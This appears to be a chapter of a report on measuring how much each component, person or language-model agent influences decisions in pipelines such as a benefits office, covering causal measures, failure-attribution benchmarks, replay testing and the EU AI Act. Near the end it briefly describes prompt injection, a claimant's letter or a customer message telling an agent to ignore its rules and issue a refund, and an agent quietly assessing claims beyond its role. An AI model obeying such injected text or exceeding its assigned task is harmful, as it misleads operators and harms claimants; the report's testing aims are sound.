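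An office can measure these effects by randomly assigning claims to the four versions. Often, though, nobody can switch the routes separately. A summary may change both what a caseworker believes and how long she spends on the file, and the office may want to know how much of the effect is due to the shorter reading time. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions that allow an estimate. For this example, they say that among claims with the same recorded facts:

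- nothing else affects both whether the tool is on and the decision
- nothing else affects both whether the tool is on and the reading time
- nothing else affects both the reading time and the decision
- the decision a claim would get with the tool on and a given reading time is unrelated to how long the caseworker would have read with the tool off

Switching the tool on at random satisfies the first two assumptions. The third probably fails in a benefits office, because complicated claims take longer to read and may also be easier to refuse. The paper calculates how much such a hidden factor could distort the estimate. The fourth assumption concerns the same claim with the tool on and off, so even a perfect experiment on the tool cannot check it.

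None of this is necessary if a tool has only one route to the decision. Its total and indirect effects are then the same, and an ordinary withholding test measures both.

### When people and software respond to each other

In many pipelines, each decision changes what the software and the people do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the simulation, an AI recommends a treatment, a clinician accepts or overrides it, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

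Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. According to the model, the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. That may be because the clinician would have disliked E and replaced it with something that worked, rather than because E was the better treatment.

An *agent-specific effect* separates these explanations by comparing three versions of events. In the first, the AI recommends E, and the model records what the clinician would do from then on. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI acts as it did in the second, but the clinician acts as she did in the first. The difference in survival between the third version and the second is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

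Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that path-specific effects can't capture this. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. The AI's early choice still affects what she does, because it affects whether the patient becomes critical. The natural path-specific calculation blocks that route, so it gives an effect of zero.

In the simulation, the researchers looked for AI recommendations that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. For close to 40% of these recommendations, the effect through the clinician was above 75 points, even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly often. This effect fell to zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

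Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the whole effect of one action in a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In their example, treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 54.4% of this effect to the change in the patient's condition and 45.6% to how the AI and the clinician would then have behaved. They use the Shapley value to divide the second part between the AI and the clinician, because the separate effects through each often don't add up to it. They suggest that if the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's later responses, she should bear 73.5% of the blame for her action instead of all of it.

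Both papers assume noise monotonicity, which roughly means that the ranking of possible results by luck stays the same whatever anyone does. For example, a patient who is lucky under one treatment would also be lucky under another. This resembles the assumption that missing evidence never helps a benefit claimant. In a simpler simulation where the researchers knew the true answer, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. Neither paper uses real patient records.

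### Measuring how much the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the person instead of the component. They object that 1/(1 + *k*) looks back at one known outcome, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. Their measure uses *entropy*, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result:

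*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible result. If half of all claims succeed, the uncertainty about a decision is 1 bit. The person's responsibility is the share of this uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known:

responsibility = *H*(decision, given the machine's output) / *H*(decision)

Suppose the machine recommends refusing half of all claims and the caseworker refuses half. She matches its recommendation 90% of the time, whether it recommends refusing or approving. The remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 47%.

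| How often she matches the machine | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 97% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The score falls slowly at first and then quickly. A caseworker who departs from the machine on one claim in ten still gets nearly half of the responsibility.

Douer and Meyer illustrate the measure with a weapon system in which a human operator makes the final decision. They assume that the operator knows how good the machine is and uses its advice rationally. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her responsibility falls below 20%. Even if both are equally good and fairly accurate, her responsibility is only 40% to 60%. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much effect on the outcome.

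However, as with the child-welfare screeners, a person can agree with a machine without relying on it. Suppose a caseworker never sees the machine's output, and each is independently right on 95% of claims. They then agree on 90.5% of claims, and the formula gives her only 45% of the responsibility for decisions she made alone.

The measure also gives odd results at the extremes. A caseworker who decides by tossing a coin gets 100%, because the machine's output doesn't help predict her decisions. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets zero, because its output predicts her decisions perfectly. The formula measures how well the machine's output predicts the decision, not whether the output changed it.

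*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) used experiments to compare the model's predictions with what people did and felt. Participants for whom the model predicted more responsibility contributed more, by the same entropy measure, and also felt more responsible.

### How people assign responsibility

Judges, juries and managers may not use any formula, so it matters whether a formula matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple but-for comparison at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups. Most people would probably agree that the three flags share responsibility for the refusal.

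People's judgements also depend on who carries out an action. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, in one version by hacking bank accounts, and the person carried out the theft. Participants judged the person more of a cause than the AI and more to blame. If the same holds in a benefits office, the caseworker who signs a refusal may get most of the blame even if she almost always follows the software's recommendation.

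Whether advice comes from an AI or a person seems to matter less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly. They shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (average score 37.8) than to an AI one (35.7).

The way researchers ask people to assign responsibility can limit the answers. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about a team assessing loan applications and moved a slider between an employee and the AI to show who was more responsible. On the slider, as with the Shapley value, one party's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. Participants therefore could not answer that both were fully responsible, as two decisive flags are under Chockler and Halpern's measure.

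### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, and some require much more information than a regulator is likely to have.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Would this outcome change without the component? | The decision rule, or a way to rerun the case |
| Degree of responsibility | How many other changes would make the component decisive? | Reruns with many combinations of components |
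| Shapley value | What share of the result belongs to each component? | The same reruns, and a choice of what replaces a component |
| Path-specific effect | How much of the effect passes through a given route? | A separate switch for each route, or data on the steps in between and strong assumptions |
| Agent-specific effect | How much of an action's effect comes from how others respond? | A model of how the software, the people and the case behave |
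| Entropy measure | How much of the decision can the machine's output not predict? | A log of outputs and decisions |

The entropy measure is the easiest to apply because an office may already keep the log it needs, but it provides the least information about cause. The but-for test is nearly as easy when the decision rule is fixed, but it fails when components overlap. Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values can handle overlap, though they are practical mainly for the parts of a pipeline that software can rerun.

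Whether a law applies to a component can depend on which measure of influence is used, and better data would not settle that choice. Suppose a law regulated any component with more than 40% of the influence on a decision. It would cover each of the three tools under the degree of responsibility (50%), but not under the Shapley value (33%) or the but-for test (0%).

The choice of formula should depend on how the result will be used. If the three suppliers owe the claimant €900 between them, the Shapley value assigns €300 to each, whereas using their degrees of responsibility as shares would charge them €1,350 in total. If a regulator is deciding which tools to inspect, a positive degree of responsibility is a better guide, because an error in any of the three could become decisive when the office replaces another tool. Someone also has to decide what "without the component" means. Without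 tool B, the office might not check incomes at all, or it might pay a clerk who would have raised the same flag.

In practice, the claimant needs to know that her claim will succeed if she can show that any two of the three flags are wrong. She can't learn this from any of the numbers.

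## Pipelines of language-model agents: finding which step caused an outcome

The claimant with three flags could at least learn which ones to challenge, because the office combined them by a fixed rule. Pipelines of language-model *agents* often have no such rule. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step, such as searching a database or handing work to another agent. Agents pass each other free text, and the same request can take a different route each time.

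Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant made of three agents. A retrieval agent finds the documents relevant to a claim, a summarising agent condenses them, and a drafting agent writes a recommendation for the caseworker. The retrieval agent's supplier describes it as a search tool. On Monday it acts as one, passing on six documents without comment. Given the same file on Tuesday, it passes on four and adds that the medical evidence looks thin, so it has also assessed the claim.

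### Naming the step that went wrong

Developers already need to trace outcomes back through such systems to know what to fix when one fails. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can do this by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 systems of agents that were trying to answer research questions. The model has to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which replacing a wrong action with a right one would have turned the failure into a success.

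Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed those until they agreed. They worked from the logs and did not test their labels by correcting the step and rerunning the system.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure on a question about how many films appear in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, though it only becomes visible at step 19.

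Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible (53.5% on average), and reading step by step was best for identifying the step where the error occurred (14.2%). The table shows the results when GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to the research question. The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on part of the same data.

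| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54% | 13% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Specialised methods do slightly better. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspected errors along those links. It named the right agent in 72.3% of all Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps. The best systems now find about half of the faulty steps, up from one in seven.

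Naming the right agent is limited evidence of a correct diagnosis. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of long runs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Totals across many runs may be more reliable than verdicts on single runs. In the long runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often. Such totals could help an office decide which supplier to call, but they would not tell a claimant what happened in her case.

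Some reported scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers insert an error at a chosen step and so know where it is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found the faulty step in 91% of Pro's runs, compared with 45% and 33% on the two parts of Who&When. They had trained their method on other runs from Pro, which explains some of the gap. Inserting errors can also leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of Pro's systems the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could score 99.7% on those runs by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

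Models that Xu and Gao trained on those labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when they added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, while models without that training lost at most 9 points. DeFA does not train on the labels, so its 80.3% on Pro is more believable, but a supplier who quotes a high score should have to show how the testers created the errors in the test.

### When experts disagree about the cause

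Unreliable labels may explain some of the missing accuracy. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Often the agents had tried several plans, and each had failed for a different reason. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts label 289 runs independently, and they disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper concludes that failures often have no single root cause.

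Which step gets the blame also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose the benefits assistant has a fourth agent that checks summaries, and it fails to notice that the summary leaves out a doctor's letter. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the summarising agent's, because it came first. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it is the checking agent's, because the run could still have recovered until that agent missed the omission. If different companies supply the two agents, each will prefer the definition that blames the other's agent.

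All these benchmarks start from a failure on a task with a known right answer. A benefits recommendation may have no agreed right answer, and an agent can influence it without making a mistake. To check a claim that an agent has little influence, the office has to change what the agent contributed and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Replaying one claimant's case

A *replay test* restores a finished run to the point just before one message, changes that message, and runs the later steps again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for this. The software can make an agent redo a step, force a different action, alter what a tool returned, edit the history or swap in another model. Because an agent may act differently each time, the tester has to run the later steps many times and compare the spread of outcomes.

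Suppose the assistant recommended refusing a woman's claim after the summarising agent left out her doctor's letter. A tester runs the drafting agent 100 times with the original summary and 100 times with a sentence about the letter added. It recommends refusal 62 times with the original summary and 24 times with the added sentence. The omission raised the chance of a recommended refusal by 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 51.

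The tester needs the 100 runs with the original summary because the agent recommended granting the claim in 38 of them, although nothing had changed. If the tester had only corrected a spelling mistake and run the agent once, the refusal would have had a 38% chance of turning into a grant. Ma and colleagues turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes by editing a plan or an instruction and rerunning the system. To measure the effect of the edits, one has to subtract the successes that unedited reruns would have produced.

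Unlike a withholding test, replay can also address a question about one person. If the two rates are exact, at least 38 of every 62 refusals with the original summary, or 61%, would have been grants with the letter. The claimant could say that the omission probably caused her refusal.

Making an agent redo its step is a different test from editing its message. Redoing the retrieval step also reruns every later step, so the outcome may change even if retrieval made no difference. Shah deals with this by looking for the latest step that still changes the outcome when redone. In the example, that rule would pick the drafting agent, because redoing the draft alone turns 38 refusals in 100 into grants. This helps find where the outcome became settled, but it would miss the omitted letter. Shah checked the method only on small artificial systems in which the true cause was known.

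Ordinary variation between runs can be very large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between runs of the same set-up. Small early differences tend to grow as a run gets longer, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), so the effect of an early agent is usually the hardest to measure.

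### What software makes easier

The earlier calculation required about 91,000 cases to show that a component changes a grant rate by less than one percentage point, because each case could be decided only once, either with or without the component. With software, an office can rerun an old file as often as it likes. Suppose that one run in ten on each file goes against the usual recommendation, and that the component has no effect on any file. Running about 1,000 old files 20 times with the component and 20 times without it would then be enough for the same one-point margin. These 40,000 runs would not delay anyone's benefits. If the component helps some claimants and hurts others, the office needs more files.

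Good logs matter as much as reruns. Chen and colleagues studied 220 failures and found that a language-model judge located the faulty step in 30% of them when it was given everything each agent had received, but in only 17% when it was given just the agents' outputs. Letting the judge rerun the system raised its success rate only from 30% to 33%, perhaps because it used the reruns to check steps it had already picked from the log.

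Copies of an agent's run restored from a saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, and no language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much this matters for real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want testers to replay the unedited run first and report how closely it matches the original.

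An office that rents a model from another company may not be able to fix the random numbers, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at settings that should remove randomness. The office also can't look inside the model, which can help find the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, located the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with at most 14% for the model's own answers. If agents send letters or make payments, the tester needs copies of these tools that do nothing in the real world, because repeated runs could otherwise send the same letter 40,000 times.

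Replay can show which drafts the assistant produces, but the office also needs an experiment with caseworkers to learn what they do with them. Suppose a caseworker adopts the draft in 30% of cases and otherwise decides from the original file. The missing letter then raises her chance of refusing by 30% of 38 percentage points, or about 11 points. If she reads the summary instead of the file, she won't see the letter when she decides for herself either, and the effect will be larger.

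### A general-purpose model with a narrow prompt

A supplier could build the document sorter by renting a general-purpose model and prompting it to put each page in one of eight folders and not to assess the claim. The same model could write the assessment if someone asked it to.

This does not rule out the EU exemption, because Article 6(3) applies to an AI *system*, which includes the prompt and the software around the model. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model is general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The sorter can therefore be a narrow system that contains a general model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, suggests that all general-purpose models could fall into the high-risk class because the draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one. That reading seems too broad,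 since the class covers systems with particular purposes.

Legal scholars disagree about whether purpose is the right test for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the clarity of the draft guidelines' rule on excluding high-risk uses. That rule helps the company that rents out the model more than it helps the sorter's supplier. The supplier wants benefits offices to use the product, so it has to rely on the exemption. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls a fixed intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because agents reach goals by routes that nobody programmed.

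Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider should start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also want software outside the model to limit the agent's permissions. By that standard, a sorting agent that can send email needs scrutiny for that ability even if its prompt never mentions email.

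An inspector can check limits of this kind. The surrounding program can reject any output except the eight folder names, and the agent's account can have permission to read files but not to change them. A prompt is weaker evidence, because it shows only what the supplier asked the model to do. It may still matter a good deal under the EU exemption, which depends heavily on the supplier's intentions.

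Even with fixed outputs, the strength of the evidence could still affect which folder the model chooses. A tester could take a doctor's letter, write a version that supports the claim less strongly, and see whether the model still files both under "medical". If weak letters end up in "other" more often than strong ones, the model is assessing evidence despite its prompt.

The summarising agent is harder to restrict, since a program can't easily reject a sentence for being an assessment. Its supplier could have people read a random sample of summaries. If they found no assessments in 3,000, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%, which still allows up to ten a year in an office with 10,000 applications a year. A random sample is also a poor test of deliberate attacks, so testers have to write letters containing them. A claimant could hide an instruction to the model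 in a letter, as in Shah's example of a customer whose message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund.

### After a model update

This evidence describes one particular version of the model. If the developer releases a new version, the office should run its stored test files again. It would need about 3,800 labelled documents for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the sorter's error rate from 2% to 3%. It would need fewer if both versions sorted the same documents. Tests of whole agent systems may also need repeating. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that if a system's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each version.

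Shah's software can swap the model at a chosen step and keep the earlier steps the same, which would show what the update changed. This works only while the old version is still available, so an office should keep that version's outputs as well as its inputs.

European law gives little guidance on when an update requires a new check. Nannini and colleagues discuss how to distinguish changes a provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. An exempt component need not meet them, so its supplier may have no record of how it behaved when it was new.

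An agent's influence can also change when a different agent is updated. Suppose the drafting agent used to search the whole file whenever something seemed to be missing, but after an update it reads only the folders it selects as relevant. The sorter makes the same mistakes as before, but the drafting agent no longer finds the misplaced pages. The sorter's supplier could rerun all its tests and find no difference. To catch the change, the office has to test the whole pipeline after an update to any part of it.
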